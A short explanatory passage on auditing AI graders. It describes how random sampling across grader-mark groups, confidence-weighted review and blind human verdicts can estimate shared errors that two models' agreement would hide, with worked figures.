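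Two essays don't simply agree or disagree, but an evaluator can sort items by an AI grader's marks and have reviewers read a sample from every group, including the items on which both outputs passed. In the grading example, the grader passed both outputs on 894 items. Reviewers who read the outputs for 300 of these would expect to find about 8 joint failures, which implies about 24 in the whole group. Adding the 16 that the grader found, after reviewers check those too, gives the true total of 40. Zhang and Martinez point out that established methods of this kind, such as prediction-powered inference, rely on choosing the labelled items at random and not on assumptions about how the model errs.

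A detector or confidence score can direct more review to suspicious items, but the others still need some chance of being selected. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked agreed claims by confidence, 23% of the most suspicious tenth were shared errors, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. Reviewing only that tenth would find less than a quarter of the shared errors. If reviewers instead check every suspicious item and a random tenth of the rest, each error they find among the rest counts as ten when estimating the total.

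Reviewers should give their own verdicts before seeing the models' verdicts or the AI grader's marks, because reviewers who know that the models agreed could be less likely to notice a shared mistake.
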